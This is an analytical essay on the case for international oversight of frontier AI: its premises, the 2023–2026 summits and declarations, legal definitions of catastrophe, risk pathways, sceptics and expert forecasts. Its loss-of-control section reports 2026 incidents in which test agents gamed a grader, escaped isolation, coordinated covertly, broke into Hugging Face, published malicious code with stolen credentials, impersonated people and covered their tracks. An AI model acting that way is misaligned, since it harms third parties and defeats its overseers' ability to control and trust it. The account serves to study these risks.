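# Catastrophic harm from AI decades ahead as a reason for international oversight: the arguments and their critics

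## The argument for international oversight and how the dispute began

Since 2023, many scientists, company heads and politicians have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) could one day do as much harm as a pandemic or a nuclear war, and that states should jointly test the most capable AI systems before that can happen. Some of them build these systems. In September 2026, the heads of major AI firms asked the United Nations to regulate their technology, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity (AsiaOne, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026).

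The opponents have less in common. Some regard forecasts of catastrophe as guesswork. Others accept the danger in principle but think it is far off, or that the damage AI does today deserves attention first. Still others have no objection to testing but do not want an international body to run it.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and draft a contract. Which models count as frontier models changes as the technology improves. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), agreed by governments that met at Bletchley Park in England and published by the UK government, defines them as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models".

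*Catastrophic harm* means mass death or comparable damage to society, up to human extinction. *Existential risk* is the narrower risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Misuse* is when people deliberately use AI to cause catastrophic harm. *Loss of control* is when an AI system causes such harm by acting against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot correct. *Present harms* are the damage AI already does, such as biased decisions, fraud, surveillance and misinformation.

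*Safety testing*, also called evaluation, is the structured examination of a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Testers may check whether a model can break into a computer network, gives useful help to someone making a pathogen, or deceives the people supervising it. Testing done before the developer releases the model or puts it to use is called *pre-deployment testing*.

*International oversight* covers any arrangement by which states jointly set standards for AI, test it, verify compliance or limit its development. In a loose arrangement, governments agree on common test methods and each examines models at home. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, describes a much tighter one. Its signatories want states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable *verification* (checking that states and companies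 do what they agreed to do), and convene governments when a model reaches a *capability threshold*, a level of ability that triggers an agreed duty.

### Six premises

The argument for international oversight has many versions, which often leave out steps. The full argument needs six premises, and each has a standard objection.

1. Advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Critics reply that nobody has shown how, and that rogue machines belong to science fiction.
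2. The chance of that harm over the coming decades is not negligible. The usual complaint is that any such probability is a guess, since there are no past cases to count.
3. It is right to act now, although the harm is uncertain and distant. Sceptics would rather wait for evidence, because rules for a technology nobody yet understands are likely to be bad rules.
4. The harm would cross borders, and national rules alone would not prevent it. Against this, a handful of countries host most frontier developers and could regulate them at home.
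5. International testing would reduce the harm. Doubters expect tests to miss the real dangers and rival states to cheat or stay out.
6. The costs, including any loss of attention to present harms, are worth bearing. Critics answer that the people whom AI already harms would pay those costs.

If all six hold, states ought to subject frontier models to international safety testing.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, has defended nearly the whole chain of argument. His 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* addresses thirteen objections in turn. He starts from the claim that nobody knows how to make a system more capable than humans behave as its developers intend. Nobody knows when such a system will arrive either, and laws and treaties take years or decades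 to put in place, so he argues that waiting for certainty could mean starting too late. In his view, companies have weak reasons to hold back because a global accident would mostly harm other people. He adds that a superhuman system out of control "would not respect any border".

In the essay, Bengio is least confident about the remedy. He says a treaty needs a common interest among the parties and a way for each to check that the others comply. Compliance is hard to check for AI because it is mostly software, which is easy to change and hide. Bengio has some hope for controls built into the specialised chips that train large models, and he calls treaties worth exploring but does not promise that they would work.

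Much of the disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. Bengio thinks the stakes are so high that anyone who says there is nothing to worry about needs very strong evidence. A critic can instead ask for strong evidence from those who want to build a costly international apparatus. Neither demand is obviously unreasonable, and people who read the same evidence often disagree on this point.

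A little arithmetic shows how the premises fit together. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if states rely on national rules alone, *L* the loss if it happens, *r* the share of that chance which international testing would remove, and *C* the cost of the testing, including whatever it takes away from other work. On a simple expected-value reckoning, oversight is worth having when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

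Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is 2 per cent, that testing would remove a tenth of it, and that the catastrophe would kill ten million people. Oversight then cuts the chance by 0.2 percentage points and saves 20,000 lives in expectation. If the tests miss the danger, or the dangerous developer is in a country outside the agreement, *r* falls to zero and oversight has no expected benefit, however large the loss would be. Premise 3, about acting under uncertainty, justifies using such a calculation when *p* is little better than an informed guess. Some people reject that step without having any particular view about AI.

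It is possible to accept most of the argument and still reject its conclusion. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?*, published by the Washington think tank Brookings in July 2025, grants that developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in almost every field, would be extremely risky while researchers cannot reliably align such systems with human purposes. It also accepts that protective measures will become necessary. But it argues that the danger is a long way off because AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician, and it concludes that most time and money should go to more urgent problems. That picture of AI's abilities was out of date by late 2026, which seriously weakens this version of the objection because its case for waiting rested on timing. Someone with other reasons for expecting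 slow progress could still hold the same position.

The United States government objects to a different part of the argument, and one could accept the first three premises and still share its objection. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI and would watch the technology closely, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

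International oversight could be justified even if the predictions of catastrophe are wrong. Someone who finds extinction by AI absurd may still want states to jointly test how useful models are to fraudsters. People worried about present harms and people worried about future ones were mostly not allies in 2023, but Bengio says they ought to be, since both want public oversight of AI.

### The 2023 extinction statement

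Warnings about uncontrollable AI are older than the current dispute. Brookings cites a 2014 warning by the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell that the long-term impact of AI would depend on "whether it can be controlled at all". The subject drew wide public attention in March 2023, when more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4.

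Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence declaration that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), reporting for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 30 May, the day it appeared, counted more than 350 signatories. Bengio signed, as did his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and professors at Chinese universities. The Center acknowledged in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that the leaders of Meta had not signed.

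The statement was deliberately brief. Its preamble explains that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to make it common knowledge how many experts shared the concern. It gives no probability, date or policy, which makes it easy to sign but also means that it supports only part of the argument for oversight. Its signatories agreed that extinction is possible, and presumably that the chance is large enough to be worth reducing, but the statement leaves open what anyone should do. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the organisation's director, went further, saying that reducing the risk "will require global action" and comparing the task to cooperation over nuclear weapons. He also said that the harms people already suffer from AI needed attention.

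The list of names showed that people who understood the technology took the worry seriously, but not that the worry was correct. Knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at forecasting its effects on society, and some of the signatories ran companies with a stake in how governments saw their products.

Critics had begun to answer before the statement came out. In mid-May Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to Hinton's warnings and the March letter by urging readers to notice when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to look at current problems. On 30 May, the day the statement came out, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) focused on the word "priority" in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They argued that a global priority should be among the most important and urgent problems humanity faces. They did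 not deny that recent advances brought new risks, perhaps including a higher chance that some future system would turn on humanity, but they argued that history gives more reason to fear the people who control a technology than the technology itself. A week later the online course provider DeepLearning.AI published a letter to its readers, *Existential Risk?* (2023). Its writer respected many of the signatories but could not see how AI would cause extinction, and asked for a conversation about realistic risks.

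These replies challenge different premises. The letter expresses doubt that the harm is possible at all. Lazar and colleagues could accept that it is possible without weakening their argument, because they dispute how much priority it should get.

### Bletchley, November 2023

The United Kingdom invited about thirty governments to a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) called it the first summit of its kind. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the resulting declaration.

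The signatories warned of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", arising from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and said the difficulty arose partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do. They did not use the word "extinction". They described many AI risks as "inherently international in nature" and concluded that cooperation between states was the best way to deal with them.

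The passages on testing are weaker. The signatories say that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which they should meet through safety testing and other measures, and "encourage" them to be open about their plans. Governments agreed to develop testing tools and public expertise, each under its own policies, which might differ with national circumstances. They also promised to support an international research network. No country committed to submitting a model to anyone else's tests, and the declaration created no body to carry out such tests.

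Of the six premises, the governments at Bletchley accepted that the harm was possible and that it was an international matter. They gave no probability. They said it was especially urgent to understand the risks and the possible responses better, but they did not agree on a response. Later supporters of oversight often cite the declaration as a consensus, which is accurate if they mean a consensus about the problem.

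On 30 October, before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations, including Amnesty International and the British and American trade union federations, told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that it was a "missed opportunity". *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) set out their complaint that the event was closed, gave too much time to speculation about "remote 'existential risks'", and let the companies that built the systems help shape the rules. Meanwhile, they said, algorithms were getting people fired and marking them down for loans because of their postcode. The organisations added that solving such problems would lay the foundations for managing future risks, so they were also proposing to tackle present problems first.

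The complaint was fair as a description of the guest list, since the summit had room for only about 100 people. It describes the declaration less well, because the signatories listed fairness, bias and privacy among the issues they called "critically important". The American vice president, Kamala Harris, tried to address both concerns in a speech in London on the summit's first day. Harris (2023), in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, said that AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons "demand global action", and added that threats already causing harm also feel existential to many people.

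### Paris, February 2025

The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, also focused on safety, and companies signed commitments on the safety of frontier AI. The third, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, had a different focus. France renamed it the AI Action Summit and invited more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. President Emmanuel Macron spoke about opportunity and announced more than €109 billion of investment. Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, wrote in *France's AI Action Summit* that AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents.

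Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the final declaration, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. China signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined, for different reasons. The American government reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral action, inclusion and the environment, and DW (2025) reported that the American vice president, JD Vance, had warned that "excessive regulation" would deter innovation. A British spokesperson complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on harder national security questions. That complaint is closer to a request for more oversight than for less. Within days, however, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

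Supporters of the Bletchley agenda were dismayed. Amodei called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity", the same phrase civil society groups had used about Bletchley for the opposite reason. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the March 2023 letter, urged countries not to sign the summit's declaration. But Brookings thought the turn away from existential risk was "all to the good" for the time being.

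Governments had turned to investment and to competition with one another, and discussion of extreme risks continued in side events. Nothing in the evidence about AI had prompted the change. CSIS notes that frontier models had become far more capable since Bletchley, and that the first International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science which Bengio coordinated, had come out only a week before the summit. Extreme risks returned to the centre of diplomacy in 2026. Leaders from some twenty countries backed the September call published by the President of the Republic of Finland, and in November nine governments and nine companies signed a text that the Dutch government published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

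## What catastrophic harm means and how AI could cause it

The governments at Bletchley warned of catastrophic harm but did not say how large a harm must be to count. That makes the first premise, that advanced AI could cause such harm, difficult to test. One definition in use counts fifty deaths as a catastrophe, while another requires the harm to reach several hundred million people. The premise is fairly easy to believe under the first definition but much harder under the second.

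### Legal and scholarly thresholds

The low figure comes from American state law. California's legislators set it in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which the legal archive AGORA (2025), in *California SB 53 September 2025*, reproduces in full. The law obliges the largest AI developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes:

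- death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people; or
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

The harm must come from a single incident in which the model did at least one of three things. The first is giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user.

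New York's legislature passed a different text in 2025, then repealed it and adopted California's definition almost word for word. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds of more than fifty people or more than one billion dollars, the same single-incident requirement and the same three kinds of conduct. Both states exclude falls in share value from property damage, and both exempt harm from information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form and lawful activity of the federal government. The law firm Wiley points out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the computing-power and revenue thresholds also match. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a large developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws differ in procedure, giving developers 15 days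 to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate.

Fifty people is a low threshold for a catastrophe, since a single hotel fire can kill that many. The two states use the figure to decide when a company must write plans and file reports, not to describe the harm that worries Bengio or Hinton.

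*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, uses a far higher threshold. It defines a catastrophe as an event that affects roughly a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people, across a wide area, and from which humanity can eventually recover. Its historical examples are the Black Death and the 1918 influenza. If recovery is impossible, it uses the term existential risk instead. Hardly any disaster confined to one country would meet this definition of catastrophe. In the dispute over oversight, catastrophic harm usually means mass death or comparable damage to society, which puts the threshold somewhere between those in the statutes and the textbook.

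*Systemic risk* has two meanings. In the European Union's AI Act, it is a legal category for risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through foreseeable damage to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition does not specify a death toll. In their textbook, Grey and Segerie use the term for harm that emerges from the way people build AI into economies and governments, without anyone intending it. An epidemic that a terrorist started with a model's help could therefore be a systemic risk under the Act but a misuse risk in the textbook, which classifies risks by cause.

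Most present harms are smaller than catastrophic ones, but some are of the same kind, and one account of catastrophe starts from that overlap.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Most writing about human extinction, like the two state laws, assumes a single catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the *decisive* hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event wipes out humanity or irreversibly reduces its potential. The standard example is a superintelligent system with the harmless-sounding goal of making paperclips. Computers, factories and energy are useful for nearly any goal, so the system acquires them, and each acquisition makes the next one easier. No economic or political force is strong enough to stop it.

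Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that this picture leaves out another route to the same end. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions build up over years and weaken society's capacity to recover, until some triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. The disruptions come from many ordinary AI systems, each affecting only part of society, and the danger comes from their combined effects, much as individually trivial greenhouse gas emissions add up to a significant total.

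Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fabricated video and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, and people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Then an AI-driven cyberattack brings down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Governments that nobody trusts cannot organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

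The weak point of the story is its last step, from a very bad decade to a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations fell without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that no earlier civilisation was as tightly connected as ours, citing COVID-19, which spread from one region worldwide and disrupted economies and supply chains. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks travel fast, but it does little to show that the world cannot recover from them. The world largely recovered from COVID-19, and the same connections that spread the disease also helped distribute vaccines.

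Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring, but grants that identifying reliable early warning signs is still an open research problem. Until someone finds such signs, the hypothesis is hard to refute, because almost any series of harmful events fits it.

The distinction between decisive and accumulative risks affects what states should do. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh proposes central controls like those on nuclear weapons, including international monitoring of advanced AI development. For accumulative risks, Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share their findings, as financial regulators do. Testing frontier models before release is much better suited to addressing decisive risks than accumulative ones.

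### Three hard cases

Suppose a cyberattack in which AI played a large part closes hospitals in ten countries for two weeks. The attack would very probably kill or seriously injure more than 50 patients, so it passes the numerical test in both American laws. It also passes the conduct test if the model ran the attack on its own, but it may not if a criminal gang directed the model and checked its work at each stage. A cyberattack counts only when it lacks meaningful human oversight, and the clause on expert help covers weapons of mass destruction but not malicious software. A lawyer might still argue that the model had evaded its developer's control. In the wider sense of "catastrophic", the case is borderline. Two weeks without hospitals would be a disaster, but the hospitals would reopen and far fewer people would die than in a pandemic.

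Governments, courts and companies could hand more and more decisions to AI systems over thirty years, because the systems are quicker and usually right, until officials and voters can no longer change course. With no incident and perhaps no deaths, the state laws would not apply, yet Grey and Segerie include the permanent disempowerment of humanity among existential risks. This could be one of the worst outcomes imaginable or an ordinary political problem, depending on whether people could reverse it if they tried, and those living through it might not know whether they could. It also doesn't quite fit Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, which ends in collapse, because here everything may go on running smoothly.

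In the last case, AI trading systems react to the same signal at the same moment and deepen a crash that bad loans had already started. Most of the loss is in share values, which California and New York exclude, and lawful trading is not among the three kinds of conduct. The EU's idea of systemic risk comes closer to covering this case because it refers to significant impact on the market. Whether AI caused the crash has no good yes-or-no answer, so it is more useful to ask how much smaller the crash would have been without AI. If AI turned a recession into a depression that impoverished hundreds of millions of people, it is fair to attribute the difference to AI and call it catastrophic.

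An international agreement that borrowed the American wording would therefore cover sudden disasters with an identifiable culprit but not slower ones. That might be sensible, because sudden disasters are easier to define and test for, but negotiators should be aware that they are making this choice.

### Misuse for biological or cyber attack

Grey and Segerie sort the causes of harm into people misusing AI, AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, and gradual effects on society. The widest survey of the evidence is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second full edition of the report that the Bletchley governments commissioned. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel, and more than 100 experts contributed, with full discretion over the content. Kasirzadeh is a listed author, and so are people who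 disagree about extinction, such as Hinton, who signed the 2023 extinction statement, and Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote a rebuttal of it. But the report came out in February 2026, five months before the incidents that now provide the most direct evidence about loss of control.

An AI-assisted biological attack would depend on several conditions. Someone must want to kill indiscriminately on a large scale. That person must get help from a model, either by defeating the developer's safeguards or by using a model that has none, and the help must include something the attacker lacked. The attacker must then produce and release the pathogen, which must spread faster than health authorities can contain it.

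The early part of this chain has more observational support than the rest. Kasirzadeh cites a 2022 experiment in which Collaborations Pharmaceuticals tested whether drug-discovery software could also help find toxic compounds resembling the nerve agent VX, and takes it as a warning that such tools lower the technical barriers. But the experiment concerned chemicals, and a nerve agent does not reproduce itself as a virus does. Grey and Segerie infer that AI will remove bottlenecks, so that one motivated person could potentially do what once took a team of experts with large resources. Written advice can make up for missing knowledge, but it helps less with laboratory skill, materials and equipment. Neither work describes an attack carried out in this way.

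The evidence is much stronger for cyberattacks. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, partly by exploiting previously unknown flaws. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's own account, predicts that many other models, including ones that anyone can download, will soon have comparable abilities. A criminal with such a model would not need to be a skilled hacker. By that autumn, attackers were already using AI agents against organisations in several countries.

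For computer break-ins to cause mass death, an attacker would have to disable something that people need to stay alive, such as electricity or water, in many places at once and for longer than reserves and repair crews could cope. Nobody has done this, with or without AI. The argument is that AI could make it possible because thousands of copies of a model can search for weaknesses quickly and at the same time, but defenders can use the same models to find and repair the weaknesses first.

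### Loss of control and the incidents of 2026

Loss of control starts with an ordinary training problem called *reward hacking*. Developers train a model by rewarding success at tasks, and the model sometimes finds a way to collect the reward without doing the task as they intended. Researchers have known about this for at least a decade. It becomes a catastrophe only if the model also gets past technical barriers, acts against its operators' wishes, carries on when they try to stop it, and does enough damage to kill large numbers of people or wreck the institutions they depend on. Incidents at three organisations in 2026 show how much of this has already happened.

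OpenAI staff were testing how well models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards reduced. The models ran as many separate copies, or *agents*, which were supposed to have no contact with the internet or one another. The agents turned an internal software service into a message board, used the same service to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to their test problems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an outside inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, which both study such behaviour. The inquiry found that about 1,200 agents took part in the unsanctioned activity between 7 and 13 July.

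No human had directed the break-in, and the agents were only trying to score well on a test. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the problems discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already obtained the required answer by cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they had misjudged how OpenAI's grading software worked, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

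People had chances to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Responders traced the alarm to the message board, and staff on duty decided the test could continue. In early July, OpenAI's security team accidentally erased the board while repairing the service for other reasons, but agents had rebuilt it by 8 July. OpenAI did not connect its models with the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July.

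In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four smaller incidents. In each one, testers told a Claude model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it online. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

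Mythos 5's written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic at first largely took this reasoning at face value and called the incidents closer to operational failures. Its researchers then replayed the episode from various points, adding stronger hints that the internet was real. The model still usually went ahead, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the reasoning had been biased towards whatever let the model continue with its task. This diagnosis is more worrying because isolating the test properly would have prevented the harm but left the bias in place.

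An agent tried to deceive people during a cybersecurity exercise at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent invented several online identities and used them to press a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code into a public software project. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The programmer refused the code, and AISI's investigators have found no resulting real-world harm.

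Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, five days before OpenAI admitted its part, and AISI is a government body with no model to sell. Both facts count against the incidents being a publicity stunt to show off powerful products, a possibility some commentators raised, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

The test conditions are a better reason for caution. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' filters, and not told the agents what they must leave alone. Errors in the set-up also made some tasks look impossible by legitimate means. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack. But some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task legitimately. Developers also routinely run tests of this kind on their newest models,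 so these conditions are normal inside the companies even though they are unusual for customers.

The early steps of the pathway have therefore been documented: models have gamed their tasks, broken through barriers, worked together without permission and lied to strangers. It is less clear whether they have pursued aims beyond the task. Anthropic found no sign of this in its four incidents, while OpenAI saw some agents stop working on their own problems and collect credentials and access that might be useful to the group.

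No model has yet kept running despite a determined attempt to shut it down. The rebuilt message board comes closest, but OpenAI's staff had erased the board without understanding what it was. Once they understood the situation, they stopped the tests and locked the main model away, and AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the first alarm. The risk of catastrophe is inferred from trends: if models a few generations on behave the same way and are much better at it, people may find out too late or be unable to intervene. It is uncertain whether models will keep behaving this way. In Anthropic's replica of one of its test situations, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent.

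### Gradual disruption

The gradual pathway has the best-documented early stage of any pathway, though its end is the most speculative. AI already harms people on a small scale. Grey and Segerie point to the AI Incident Database, which holds more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, including car crashes and biased decisions on hiring and loans.

Next, the harms have to reinforce one another. Kasirzadeh supports this step mostly with evidence from other fields. When one power station fails, the load shifts to others and can bring them down too. A small error by one automated trading program can set off a chain of responses by the rest. AI systems that take one another's output as input could plausibly fail in the same way. The analogy is reasonable, but nobody can measure trust in courts or newspapers the way engineers measure the load on a power line.

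For this pathway to end in catastrophe, society must then become steadily less able to recover, and the evidence for this step is very thin. People also grow warier of fake videos, and governments pass laws and retrain workers, so the damage would have to outpace this adaptation for many years. The figures in the 2040 scenario, such as the 40 per cent of jobs lost, are illustrative assumptions, not forecasts. Still, someone who doubts that machines will ever act against their makers could find this pathway the most believable of the three, since it requires only more of what is already happening.

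### The sceptics' case

El Louadi (2025), of the University of Tunis, argues against the prospect of catastrophe in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. The paper, dated 30 November 2025, criticizes two works from that year, the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. El Louadi reads both as depending on a chain of reasoning that goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965, in which a machine able to design better machines sets off an "intelligence explosion" that produces a superintelligence with goals that prove lethal to humans. El Louadi says that this chain requires sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness, and lethal misalignment that nobody can fix, and that researchers had observed none of the three sixty years after Good.

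El Louadi supports this with several kinds of evidence. Self-improvement experiments produced modest gains that levelled off after a cycle or two. Human researchers devised every major design advance between 2023 and 2025. Performance rose smoothly as developers used more computing power. Annual spending on research and development grew from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the annual gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, shrank from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. El Louadi argues that each step should have become cheaper if machines were improving themselves.

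El Louadi sees the known faults of AI models as mundane. Models make things up because they complete patterns too confidently, and their bias comes from the data. Their habit of flattering users suggests too much deference to humans, which is hardly what one would expect of a system that might seize power. El Louadi therefore divides AI risks into observable ones (job losses, bias and the concentration of power) and speculative ones (superintelligence and self-improvement), and wants governments to deal with the observable ones. The paper also includes the charge that talk of extinction serves the companies' interests, but even if that were true, it would not show that the danger is unreal.

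Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. MMLU has a maximum score of 100, so gains must shrink as models approach it, however their abilities are changing. The lack of an intelligence explosion over sixty years is also limited evidence. If an explosion requires machines roughly as good as people at AI research, nobody should have expected one in 1985, and its absence then is no evidence about whether it can happen. Only the last few years offer a real test, and El Louadi concedes that data up to 2025 cannot rule out a later acceleration.

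Of the three items, self-improvement has held up best. AI systems do much more of the work than they did in 2025. They write most of the code at the leading laboratories, and Claude reviewed 9.2 million flagged transcripts when Anthropic searched for further incidents. But people still choose the goals and decide what to train. Nobody has shown the "sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement" that El Louadi asks for, although the claim that humans do all the important work is much weaker than it was.

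The claim about strategic awareness no longer holds in its plain sense. El Louadi does not define the term, but the agents at OpenAI divided up their work, waited for one another's signals and reasoned about how the grader would judge them. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic's researchers examined the internal activity of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, during behavioural tests. In about 29 per cent of transcripts, they found signs that the model suspected a test but had not written so. Under a stricter definition, which requires a machine to have long-term plans of its own, nobody has observed strategic awareness. However, the paper's description of current models as "narrow" is hard to apply to agents that plan break-ins over several days and impersonate people.

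The remaining item is lethal misalignment that cannot be repaired. Misaligned models have now attacked real systems, but none of the three organisations reported a death, and the lower rates in Anthropic's newer models suggest that work can reduce the problem. El Louadi says, without citing a source, that catastrophic failures have become far rarer each year. Even if that is right, rarer failures need not mean less danger. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had released, and also as more capable of working around restrictions. If failures become half as frequent but each does three times the damage, the expected damage rises by half. It is also odd to demand evidence of this item, since only the catastrophe itself would be conclusive.

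El Louadi's argument applies to superintelligence and largely doesn't affect the other pathways. A terrorist could use a capable model to cause catastrophic harm without an intelligence explosion. The harms that El Louadi accepts as real, such as lost jobs, polluted information and power concentrated in a few companies, are also nearly the same as those that make up Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario.

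## How likely the harm is, how soon, and what long-range forecasts are worth

Premise 2 is that the chance of catastrophic harm from AI over the coming decades is not negligible. Nobody can check this by counting past cases, as an insurer counts car crashes, because there are none. The figures in the debate are estimates, which critics call guesses, by AI specialists and by *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions with short horizons.

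### Estimates of the chance

The most recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since mid-2025. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers given that August and September by 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers, plus 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

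In the ninth wave of its panel, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about disasters of two sizes. The smaller was an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave this a 62 per cent chance, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the median member of the public 35 per cent. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of coming by 2035. They most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. The death toll is about the same as in California's definition of catastrophic risk, so the median expert and the median superforecaster think harm on roughly that scale is more likely than not.

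The larger disaster was an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. This is about the threshold that Grey and Segerie set for a catastrophe. Experts answered under two assumptions about AI in 2030, that it is only a capable assistant (slow progress) or that it matches or surpasses the best humans at both intellectual and physical work (rapid progress). The institute had used the same death toll in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, so the two sets of medians are comparable.

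| Chance that AI causes such a catastrophe | by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

AI in late 2026 is already well beyond a capable assistant in intellectual work, so the slow-progress figures look out of date. But the rapid scenario also includes physical work, and may not arrive by 2030.

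From June to October 2022, the tournament's 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters, made forecasts, discussed them in teams, and competed for prizes by writing persuasive explanations. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that 88 superforecasters and 30 AI experts answered the question about catastrophe. The median forecast for human extinction by 2100, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, was 0.38 per cent among superforecasters and 3 per cent among AI experts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's forecasts.

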